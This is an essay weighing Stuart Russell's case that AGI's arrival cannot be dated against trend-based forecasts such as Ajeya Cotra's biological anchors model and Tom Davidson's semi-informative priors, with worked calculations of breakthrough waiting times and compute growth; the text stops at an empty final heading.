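# Stuart Russell's case against dating AGI, compared with forecasts from scaling trends

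## What Russell says is missing, and what he has said about dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can quickly learn to perform well at any task where humans can perform well. A chess program is not AGI, however strong it is, because it can only play chess. Forecasters call an estimate of when AGI will arrive a timeline, but they also use the word for other levels of AI, so it helps to check which level they mean. A timeline can be a single date or a set of probabilities spread over dates. In a November 2026 debate, for instance, two AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's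 median date for full automation, a different milestone, was 2040.

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive often disagree about what it still needs. It may mostly need more compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Giving the same kind of method more compute, more data or a bigger model is called scaling. If scaling is enough, a forecaster can measure how fast compute and performance have grown and extend the trend. But AGI may instead need conceptual breakthroughs, new ideas about how to build intelligent systems, which have no obvious trend to extend. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, also separates scaling from paradigm shifts, but it does so for the later progress from AGI to superintelligence.

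Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. According to his World Economic Forum profile, he also founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. He thinks AGI requires several new ideas and that nobody can say when they will come, a view he set out most fully in *Human Compatible* (2019).

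Russell has a strict sense of what counts as a new idea. In his interview with Martin Ford for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he discussed Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Newspapers reported a breakthrough, but Russell called it a demo. He said the real breakthroughs were in how a chess program looks ahead, how it limits the moves it examines and how it scores a position. Researchers had worked these out some 30 years earlier, and gradual refinement and faster hardware followed. He similarly traced recent successes in speech recognition to neural networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

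### The four missing breakthroughs

*Human Compatible* starts its argument with a thought experiment in which AI's leading experts, working as one team with unlimited resources, try to combine the field's best ideas into a single human-level system. Russell concluded in 2019 that the system would fail because it would not understand what was going on around it, foresee the consequences of its actions, or know what people wanted. He argued that bigger computers would not help, because "faster machines just give you the wrong answer more quickly". He says researchers can work out what is missing by thinking through how such a system would fail, and he names four things.

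**Language and common sense.** A machine that really understood language could learn what people have written down over thousands of years instead of rediscovering it all from raw sensor data. The systems Russell knew in 2019 could extract little more than simple facts from clear sentences. As a harder task, he imagines giving a machine all the documents that existed when 1973 ended and asking it to predict, with reasons, how the attempt to impeach President Nixon over Watergate would turn out. Even easy questions need common sense. A fourth-grade test asks whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass would be the best surface for a roller-skate race. To answer, a program has to know that people wear the skates and that the "surface" is what they skate on, not what the spectators sit on.

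Reading takes knowledge, and most knowledge comes from reading. A Carnegie Mellon University project called NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning) tried to get around this problem by building up knowledge from English text on the web. Between 2010 and 2018 it acquired over 120 million beliefs, but it had confidence in only 3 percent of them and relied on people to remove false ones such as "Nepal is a country also known as United States". Errors in its stored beliefs caused errors in its later reading. Although Russell includes this problem among the things still missing, he suspected that no single breakthrough would solve it. He thought the basic approach was right and might eventually work with richer ways of representing facts, better handling of uncertainty and a good supply of hand-coded knowledge.

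**Cumulative learning of concepts and theories.** In September 2015 the LIGO observatory detected gravitational waves from two black holes that had merged 1.4 billion years before. Physicists knew what shape of signal to look for because Einstein's theory of general relativity had predicted it. That theory built on concepts developed over centuries, such as mass, force and the electric field. Russell denies that any system could infer merging black holes from raw sensor data without concepts like these to build on.

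Russell says two abilities are missing here. The first is deciding which data are relevant. The day of the week helps to predict traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge but not gravitational waves, and in 2019 a human engineer made that choice for the program. The second is inventing new concepts. Russell imagines a robot that learns backgammon by watching people play. It notices that a player usually moves one or two pieces but sometimes three or four, and that the larger moves follow rolls such as 1-1 or 5-5. If it can add the concept of "doubles" to its vocabulary, it can state the rule far more briefly. Programs could already do this in simple cases, he wrote, but in complex ones the number of possible new concepts becomes enormous. He was intrigued that deep networks (neural networks with many layers) find useful intermediate features of images, such as eyes and legs, by very simple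 learning methods. He thought that if researchers understood how, they might be able to do the same for scientific concepts.

Russell considers **discovering high-level actions** the most important step towards human-level AI. He illustrated the problem to Ford with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which can look 20 or sometimes 30 steps ahead. A person's most basic steps are the signals that go to the muscles, and typing a paragraph takes tens of millions of them. Looking 30 such steps ahead would let a robot plan only the next few milliseconds.

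Simple arithmetic suggests why a faster computer is a poor remedy. If a program has two options at every step and checks every possible sequence, each further step doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only about ten steps further ahead in the same time. AlphaZero does much better by searching selectively, but planning would have to extend from tens of steps to tens of millions. People manage this by planning in layers. If every action breaks down into ten smaller ones, seven layers connect one large plan to ten million muscle signals, and no one has to arrange more than ten items at a time. Russell reckons that real human activity has dozens of layers. In a later interview, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he gave examples ranging from tiny movements of the steering wheel to driving to work to bringing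 up children.

Russell wrote in 2019 that existing algorithms could plan with the layers if somebody supplied them, but that a method for building them was missing. His example is a robot that knows only that it can send currents to its motors. A trainer can easily get it to stand up by rewarding it whenever its head moves farther from the ground, but then the trainer already knows what standing up is. Russell wants the robot to discover for itself that standing up is useful because it can then walk or see over a wall. He wrote that this could happen "any moment" if someone put existing ideas together in the right way.

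**Managing mental activity.** The last missing ability is deciding what to think about next. For each move, AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, performs millions or billions of small computations, and it chooses fairly sensibly which lines of play to explore. But all the computations are of one kind. Russell estimates that Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, probably made no more than a few thousand per move, but of many kinds. Lee could divide the board into smaller contests, set himself the goal of keeping a group of stones alive, or dismiss a whole class of moves because they ignored a threat. According to Russell, nobody knew how to make a machine organise such a mixture, or how to allocate its computing time so that it reaches good decisions quickly.

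Russell says that once researchers have solved these problems there may be more, "but not very many more", and that the only way to be sure is to build the system and see. His estimates have varied. In a Daily Telegraph interview, which Gulf News reprinted as *Will AI rule the world?*, he spoke of "at least half a dozen significant steps" before superintelligent machines. He told Ford that the missing breakthroughs were comparable in magnitude to a dozen of those from the previous 60 years of AI. Both figures are rough, and he offers no method for counting undiscovered ideas.

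Russell also told Ford that many of the conceptual building blocks for AGI "are already here", and that some have been for decades. Logic gives researchers a way to represent knowledge and reason with it, and deep learning gives them an impressive way to learn. He thought the unsolved problem was how to combine them. He pointed to probabilistic programming, which lets people write down what they know as a model, including uncertainties, and then draw conclusions from new data. The monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty uses this approach. Its model describes how seismic signals travel through the earth and where the detectors are, and the system uses each day's raw readings to infer what seismic events took place and which might be nuclear explosions.

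### What he has said about dates

Russell's earliest estimate reached the press against his wishes, as he recounts in *Human Compatible*. At a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015, someone asked him when superintelligent AI might arrive. The meeting's rules forbade attributing remarks to participants, but Russell still began his answer with "Strictly off the record". He said that, barring catastrophes, it would probably happen in the lifetime of his children, who were quite young and might live much longer than many of the people in the room. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph published an article that named him, with pictures of Terminator robots and a headline about "sociopathic" robots that could overrun the human race "within a generation". The headline made his estimate sound more urgent than it was, because a generation is much shorter than the life of a young child who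 benefits from future medicine.

When Ford asked Russell for a prediction in 2018, he at first declined. He said the missing breakthroughs "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines", so nobody can make a quantitative prediction about them. Ford then asked whether he expected AGI in his own lifetime. Russell replied that, when pressed, he would sometimes say he expected it in his children's lifetime, and admitted that this was "hedging a bit", since life-extension technology could lengthen their lives. He also said AGI was not thousands of years away, and probably not even hundreds, because researchers understood the breakthroughs well enough to describe them, they had inklings of the solutions, and more clever people than ever were working on them.

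In the book, Russell gives three reasons for refusing to name a date. First, past predictions have been badly wrong. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky thought the problem would be substantially solved within a generation. Second, there is no clear threshold to put a date on, because machines will become superhuman in one area after another. Third, Russell considers the breakthroughs inherently unpredictable. He quotes a 1977 interview in which John McCarthy, a founder of the field, said the task called for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". McCarthy wanted the Einsteins first, meaning insight before large-scale engineering, and expected it all to take "five to 500 years".

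A page later, though, Russell mentions "My timeline of, say, eighty years", which runs to about 2099 if counted from 2019. He calls it considerably more conservative than the view of the typical AI researcher, citing surveys in which most expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. Russell does not say how to read the eighty years. They may restate the 2015 remark, as a period within which superintelligent AI will probably have arrived, which leaves plenty of room for it to come much sooner. The comparison with the surveys suggests that they are a central estimate, which would put the most likely date much later. He does give something like a lower limit, calling success "quite unlikely" in the next few years, and he was fairly confident of "some breathing space" because the field needed several breakthroughs.

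The milestones also differ, since Ford asked about AGI and the eighty years refer to superintelligent AI. This difference matters less for Russell than it would for most forecasters. He told Ford that an AGI past kindergarten reading level would soon know far more than any human, because it could read every book.

In interviews about the book, Russell also both declined to give dates and offered estimates. He gave Danny Fortson of The Times of London the estimate "in my kid's lifetime", which Fortson took to mean the next 70 or 80 years, but admitted that he was probably wrong. Russell told getAbstract that human-level AI was "several breakthroughs away" but that breakthroughs can happen overnight, as when Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction a day after Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy. In the Telegraph interview that Gulf News carried, he mentioned serious, prominent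 researchers who thought only five years remained, but he didn't say that he agreed.

In *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the journal Daedalus, Russell gave no estimate of his own. He wrote it after the release of GPT-3, an early large language model, and called the idea that AGI simply needs more data or computing power "overly optimistic". He observed that language systems processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any human has ever read, yet their understanding was still brittle and "often parrot-like". He repeated McCarthy's "five to 500 years" and added that it "remains true today". That range is so wide that it is close to no forecast at all, though Russell also reported that the vast majority of AI researchers expected human-level AI within the century, and said that there is no fundamental obstacle to it. When the publisher reissued the book with an afterword in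 2023, he kept the line in the preface that nobody can predict exactly "on what timeline" the technology will develop.

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (December 2025), Russell gave a 75 percent chance that the AI bubble would burst. He hoped that a crash might bring "a decade of respite" in which to redirect the technology towards safe systems, though he still expected AGI to arrive eventually. This hope is a little surprising, because he had said that the breakthroughs have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines. If a collapse in investment could delay AGI by ten years, money has some effect on the date. The two statements can be reconciled, because money also pays for researchers, and in 2018 he had cited the "enormous resources" going into AI as a reason to expect breakthroughs at a high rate.

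In November 2026, Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, could within a year become powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people (Daily Baltic, *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands*, 2026). He worried that users would remove the safeguards and make biological weapons. This forecast is about misuse and does not depend on AGI. He had made a similar distinction in the Daedalus essay, where he was willing to sketch how existing AI would probably develop over the next decade but called the breakthroughs that lead to general-purpose AI "much harder to predict".

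## Does the need for breakthroughs rule out a forecast?

Russell never sets out his case against dating AGI as a formal argument, but it's easy to reconstruct as one.

1. AGI needs new concepts, and not only larger versions of existing systems.
2. When those concepts arrive does not depend on the amount of data or the speed of the hardware.
3. Nobody can make a quantitative prediction about something that arrives in this way.

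Russell concludes that nobody can put a date on AGI. In *Human Compatible*, he aims this argument at futurists who extend the growth of computing power and mark the years when machines will overtake insect brains, mouse brains, human brains and finally all human brains together. He calls their charts "meaningless". Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, which appeared a year later, also starts from the computing power of brains but treats the comparison far more carefully.

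### Circuits and programs

Russell thinks bigger neural networks will not be enough for AGI because, he says, a neural network is a circuit. Numbers flow through a fixed arrangement of connections, and training adjusts the strength of each connection. A program, by contrast, can use variables and loops, so one line can cover any number of cases.

Russell illustrates the difference with a rule of Go, that a player may place a stone on any empty intersection. The rule takes one sentence in English and about as much space in first-order logic, which can make statements about "all locations" and "all times". Propositional logic cannot express "all", so it needs a separate statement for each of the 361 intersections at each of about 300 moves, or more than 100,000 copies of one rule. He told Ford that payroll software written as a circuit would be billions of pages long. According to Russell,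 neural networks have roughly the expressive power of propositional logic. A system with this limitation also has trouble learning, because it needs separate examples for each location and time, whereas a person needs only one or two in total.

Go programs sometimes learn a rule imperfectly. In 2022 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a program stronger than the version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol. He used a strategy found by an automated search for weaknesses, which *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes as simple enough for a person to understand. The strategy exploits groups of stones that form a ring. A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and a group without any is captured. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for branching groups but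 fails for rings. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on these defeats, doubts that this is the whole explanation, since KataGo handles some simpler problems of the same sort. A programmer could write a few lines of code that count liberties correctly for a group of any shape. So the case fits Russell's description, although it doesn't prove that a network can't represent the correct rule.

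The circuit argument has two problems. First, modern networks don't store a separate copy of each rule for each location. The networks in Go programs apply the same weights all over the board, and transformers, the networks behind large language models, do the same at every position in a text. Second, a language model does not have to answer in a single pass. It can write out intermediate steps and read them back, a practice called chain of thought.

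William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much this helps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it must answer at once, it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the question is. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, this prevents it from solving some simple problems for inputs of every length, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Each step it writes gives it another pass through its layers. If the number of steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a simple computer with a fixed amount of memory. If the number can grow as a power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which include most of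 what people call practical computation. The proofs assume an idealised transformer with room for all those steps, and real models have limited room. But real computers have limited memory too, and people still regard them as more than circuits. A language model can also write an ordinary program and run it, and the whole system then has the expressive power of the programming language.

These results concern what a system can express. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or how many examples it would take. Russell's argument about learning is stronger. In February 2026, according to a published summary of his appearance on the AI Futures podcast, he still called programs "massively more expressive" than circuits, but he also complained that AI may need billions of examples to learn what a person learns from four or five. That complaint stands even if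 the one about expressiveness fails, but it has weakened. In 2019 he wrote that deep networks would need more examples than the universe could ever supply, and they have since picked up a great deal of general knowledge from a finite stock of text. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it showed that a model trained once on a large amount of text could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions.

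Russell anticipated another objection, that the brain is itself a circuit. He replied that it is also made of atoms, but nobody expects to produce intelligence by collecting lots of atoms, because they have to be arranged in the right way. This is a good reply, but it implies that some arrangement of circuits would produce intelligence. He also allows that the missing capacity for logic may emerge in deep learning systems. These points reduce his first premise to the empirical claim that current training methods won't find the right arrangement, which no theorem about circuits can settle.

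People who forecast from scaling answer this claim by pointing to past progress. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-4 mainly took more compute, along with many modest improvements in efficiency. The reasoning models that followed in 2024 added reinforcement learning, a decades-old technique, on problems with checkable answers. The model tries a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct solution. On this view, a few fairly simple ideas have brought the field a long way, and language models have often done things that critics said they never would. Russell's co-author Peter Norvig is partly persuaded. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk from July 2024, Russell reported that Norvig thinks the field already has the basic template for AGI, much as the Wright brothers had the basic template for an aeroplane. Russell disagreed, saying "we are missing many basic concepts", and suggested that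 large language models may be a detour.

Russell's best reply is that past progress doesn't show what the remaining problems require. On the podcast he compared the industry to engineers who see a steam generator the size of a living room and decide to enlarge it into a gigawatt power station. The generator does get more powerful as it grows, so the engineers can't learn from its early improvement where the design will fail. But the reply depends on what counts as a breakthrough. If training models to reason counts as one, breakthroughs have been arriving fairly often, and if it doesn't, AI can gain important abilities without any. Russell needs a way to say in advance which abilities require a new concept, and his list of four is the closest he comes to one.

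### Data, hardware and the arrival of ideas

Even if AGI does need new concepts, hardware may affect when they come. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress levels off, and then someone overtakes them with a general method that uses more computation. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

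Sutton and Russell hardly disagree about the history. Both would say that Deep Blue used decades-old ideas on very fast hardware. Russell stresses that the hardware would have been useless without those ideas, while Sutton stresses that the ideas had not been enough to win on slower machines.

The image-recognition result of 2012 shows why it's hard to separate breakthroughs from scaling. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton spent five to six days training a deep neural network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics chips designed for video games. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 percent of test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best entry in that year's ImageNet competition. The basic design dated from the late 1980s, though the researchers added some newer techniques. They wrote that their results should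 improve simply with faster chips and bigger datasets. Russell told Ford it had been "something of a surprise" that the field had possessed the tools for perception for decades without using them properly.

That surprise counts against his second premise. In 1995 nobody knew that neural networks were the breakthrough for vision, because no machine was powerful enough to demonstrate it. More compute let researchers recognise which of their old ideas was the important one, and it also affects which ideas they have next. The transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017, processes all the words of a text in parallel during training, and much of its appeal was that this suited graphics chips. So "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines" is too strong. He could defend the more modest claim that nobody has measured how many new ideas a tenfold increase in compute produces,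 and that a forecaster who knows next year's chip production still can't predict next year's discoveries from that.

AI that does research would make the pace of new ideas depend much more directly on hardware. People have produced all of the field's breakthroughs so far, and the supply of talented people grows slowly. If AI systems can take over some of their work, as they have begun to do, a laboratory with more chips has, in effect, more researchers. Growth in compute, which Russell considers irrelevant, might then bring the missing concepts sooner.

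How much AI speeds up research depends on which part of the work it can do. Suppose half of a project's time goes into writing code and running experiments, and the other half into working out what to try. Even if AI made the first half instantaneous, the project would only go twice as fast. Russell could add that inventing new concepts is one of the abilities he thinks AI lacks, so AI would help least with the second half, where help is most needed. This defence is reasonable as long as AI contributes few original ideas. If AI starts to contribute them, the defence fails, and so does much of the first premise.

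### Rutherford, Szilard and the odds

Russell's favourite evidence that breakthroughs are unpredictable comes from nuclear physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times the next morning and, later that day, thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split more nuclei. In Russell's telling, the problem of releasing nuclear energy went from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than twenty-four hours.

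"Essentially solved" is generous, because Szilard had a mechanism but did not know which element would sustain it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the fission of uranium only in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then explained what had happened. In 1939 Szilard observed that uranium gives off extra neutrons when it splits, which a chain reaction requires. This was not yet a chain reaction, although Russell says that Szilard demonstrated one in his laboratory a few years after his walk. Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining reaction on December 2, 1942, in a reactor it had built in Chicago. That was more than nine years after Rutherford's speech, and it had required a second unforeseen discovery and a large engineering project.

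Even in the longer version of the story, Rutherford was wrong, because he had effectively said "never". But his mistake was to be certain. If a colleague had given atomic energy a 10 percent chance within ten years, that forecast would have been reasonable. The story is also a single case, which Russell picked because the idea came so quickly. Many other hoped-for discoveries have taken decades.

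An event can be unpredictable in its timing and still have a well-defined probability. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, yet physicists know the probability that it will do so within an hour. Russell can fairly answer that physicists have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay, while the first AGI will arrive only once, so there is no frequency to measure. Any probability for its arrival therefore has to involve judgement. Russell makes such a judgement himself when he calls success in the next few years "quite unlikely", which is a probability expressed in words.

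Tom Davidson tried to make that kind of judgement systematic in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A prior is a probability assigned before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson asked what a person should believe if they knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not yet succeeded. The method is unusually relevant to Russell's argument because it requires no knowledge of scaling laws or missing concepts, and no view of how AGI will be built.

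In the simplest version, each year is one attempt, with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson's preferred probability for the first year was 1 in 300, based on how often ambitious research fields reach their central goals and how often very high-impact technologies appear. Every failed year lowers the estimate a little. If the first-year chance is 1 in *N* and *n* years have failed, the chance for the next year is 1 in (*N* + *n*). The 65 years from 1956 to 2020 therefore give 1 in 365 for 2021, and adding up the chances through 2036 gives about 4 percent. Davidson also ran versions that measured attempts by research effort or compute instead of calendar years. Both were growing quickly, so these versions counted more attempts in the coming years and gave higher probabilities. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

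A forecaster can therefore assign a probability to AGI without knowing the route to it. The estimate may not be worth much, because the figure of 1 in 300 comes from loose historical comparisons and the method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. An observer in late 2026 who used only this prior would be discarding most of the evidence. But even a rough estimate is enough to rebut Russell's third premise, which says that a quantitative prediction is impossible.

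Russell's remarks also allow a cruder calculation, which is an illustration and not his forecast. If the four missing abilities are four breakthroughs that arrive one after another, at random, at an average rate of 12 every 60 years, then each takes five years on average and all four take 20. The rate is loosely based on his comment to Ford about a dozen breakthroughs in the last 60 years of AI. The median is a little lower than the average, at about 18 years, because a few very long waits pull the average up. There is an 80 percent chance that the total falls between about 9 and 33 years. Doubling the rate would halve all these times.

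Russell's comment to Ford could also mean that a dozen breakthroughs are still missing. At the same rate, those would take 60 years on average. A forecaster who doesn't know the number or the rate can assign probabilities to several values of each. The last row of the table gives equal weight to two, four and eight breakthroughs and, separately, to half, one and two times the original rate.

| Breakthroughs needed | Rate | Average wait | Median | 80 percent range |
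|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 per 60 years | 20 years | 18 years | 9 to 33 years |
| 4 | 24 per 60 years | 10 years | 9 years | 4 to 17 years |
| 12 | 12 per 60 years | 60 years | 58 years | 39 to 83 years |
| 2, 4 or 8 | 6, 12 or 24 per 60 years | 27 years | 19 years | 4 to 63 years |

Uncertainty about the number and the rate hardly moves the median, but it makes the range more than twice as wide. It also raises the probability that all the breakthroughs come within ten years, from 14 percent with exactly four breakthroughs at the original rate to 28 percent in the mixed case.

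The calculation also supports Russell's reason for expecting some breathing space, which was that AGI needs several new ideas. At the original rate, the chance of one breakthrough arriving within two years is 33 percent, while the chance of four is less than one in a thousand.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful. Different groups work on different problems at once, so the breakthroughs need not come one after another. Engineers may need years to turn the last idea into a working system, as they did with neural networks and nuclear reactors. And if AI speeds up research, the rate won't stay constant. If every breakthrough doubled the speed at which the next one came, the average wait for all four would fall from 20 years to just over nine. The formula is easy to adjust for each of these objections, but nobody has the data to choose between the adjustments, so its precise answers rest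 on imprecise inputs. Russell is right that this rules out a confident date, but it doesn't rule out a forecast that spreads probability over a wide range of dates.

### Preparing without a date

Russell thinks the lack of a date is no reason to relax. He argues that the right time to start worrying about a serious problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, governments would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because they could not say in advance how much time it needed. He points out that NASA already works on planetary defence, although it knows of no asteroid that poses a significant risk in the next hundred years.

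Russell was answering Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher who had compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* found the asteroid reply convincing, partly because Russell assumes only that AI will at some point become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing. His argument does not require a sudden takeoff.

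The comparison is imperfect because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead and know roughly what they would have to deflect, while nobody knows when AGI will come or how it will work. The uncertain timing is a reason to start earlier, although some of the early effort may then go into protecting against the wrong kind of system. That risk is a reason to choose work that would be useful for many designs, and perhaps to hold some money back, but it doesn't justify waiting for a date that may never be available.

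Even so, this argument depends on a rough forecast. If the chance of AGI in the next fifty years were one in a billion, preparing for it now would be a waste of money. Russell thinks the chance is far higher, and he warns that superhuman AI might arrive considerably sooner than expected, as nuclear fission did.

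## How trend-based models produce a date, and where they can fail

A forecaster who extends a trend must decide how far it has to go to reach the milestone. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based that distance on biology. Her biological anchors model forecasts when an AI developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single system whose copies would together change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. This milestone, transformative AI, is close to AGI but not identical, because AI could transform the economy and still fail at some things any person can learn.

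The model compares the compute training would need with the compute a developer could buy. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increase what a developer can buy. The forecast depends on when the two amounts meet.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) starts from a central estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She expects AI designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain, so she multiplies this by ten. A transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For text, that is three or four words.

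The futurists' charts that Russell calls meaningless stop roughly here, at the speed of a brain. Cotra doesn't assume that a computer this fast would be intelligent. Somebody would still have to train the model, and most of her report is about what the training would cost. For a neural network she multiplies three numbers:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

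The number of examples needed depends on the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the network. Judging by the networks of 2020, a model of this speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Cotra uses a scaling law, a formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute, which researchers fit to training runs of different sizes. She estimates that the examples needed grow as the 0.8 power of the parameters, so a network twice as large needs about 1.7 times as many. That gives roughly 10¹³ examples. If each lasted one second, training would take about 10²⁹ FLOP, although Cotra uses ranges instead of single values and gets a somewhat higher figure.

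But one second may be far too short. Feedback on a next-word prediction arrives almost at once, while feedback on a research project may take a year. Cotra calls this delay the effective horizon and considers it her biggest source of uncertainty. She divides it into short (up to about 17 minutes), medium (up to about 12 days) and long (up to about 32 years) ranges, each with its own anchor.

Cotra adds three anchors that use biology differently. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does from birth to age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP, multiplied by roughly a thousand because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The genome anchor assumes a model that runs at the brain's speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor is the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor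 was about as complex as a nematode worm, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time, each doing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra also cuts off the low end of each range. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train and cost around $1 million. If that much compute were enough for a transformative model, she reasons, some company would probably have built one already.

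The table combines Cotra's weights with the central requirements in *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

| Anchor | Central requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
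| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

Cotra gives the lifetime anchor low weight partly because AI needs many more examples than a person to learn a similar skill. Russell also points to this gap, but he treats it as a sign that a concept is missing, while Cotra treats it as something more compute can make up for.

### From a training run to a year

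Cotra assumes that the price of compute halves every two and a half years and that better algorithms halve the amount of compute required every two to three years, both up to a limit. She expects spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. Her probability for a given year is the share of her estimates of the required compute that a developer could afford by then.

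According to Epoch AI, the result is a probability of about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought a reasonable person could choose inputs that gave a median anywhere from 2040 to 2080, and *Draft report on AI timelines*, her post releasing the report, warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She moved her estimate earlier because she had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, thought short-horizon training more likely to be enough, and had seen AI improve faster than she expected.

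A simplified example, which is not anyone's forecast, shows how growth turns a compute requirement into a date. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP and that this figure grows 4.5-fold a year, close to the 4.2-fold yearly growth since 2010 reported by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. The number of years until a training run reaches the required size is the logarithm of the required increase divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, then effective compute, the forecasters' term for compute and algorithmic efficiency combined, grows 13.5-fold a year.

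| Requirement | Compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Algorithms also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 6.1 years | 3.5 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 15.3 years | 8.8 years |

The two compute requirements differ by a factor of a million, yet the dates they produce are only five to nine years apart. The growth rate affects the dates far more. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year and algorithms did not improve, reaching the two requirements would take 23 and 57 years.

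The table also shows why forecasters should check whether anyone could pay for such a trend before extending it. If hardware prices fall as Cotra assumes, reaching 10³⁰ FLOP in six years through compute alone would raise the cost of the largest run about 1,800-fold, for example from $100 million to $180 billion. A run of 10³⁶ FLOP after 15 years would cost more than a hundred times the world's annual output. This is why Cotra caps spending, and why her dates are so much later than those in the table.

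### Russell's place in the model

Russell's view belongs in the last 10 percent of Cotra's weights. She gives two reasons why even her long-horizon estimate might be too low. She may have underestimated the quantities, or current training methods may be incapable of finding a transformative model, even if the network could be one. The second reason is close to Russell's argument about circuits.

Cotra wrote that she could imagine somebody defending 25 percent for this last category, but not 50 percent or more. She argues that the evolution anchor already allows for training runs almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anyone could afford in 2020. Few experts have thought about what a run of that size could do, so she doubts they can be confident it would fail.

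Suppose Russell gave this category 50 percent anyway and reduced the other weights in proportion. The probability of transformative AI before 2050 would fall from 47 to about 26 percent, and before 2100 from 78 to about 43 percent. But those figures would not be his forecast, because Cotra assumes that if none of her anchors is enough, transformative AI won't arrive this century. She calls this assumption somewhat conservative. Russell's remarks suggest that it is much too conservative for him, since he expects the missing ideas to come and has put superintelligent AI within his children's lifetime. The model can represent the belief that scaling will fail, but it doesn't estimate what researchers would discover next.

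### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

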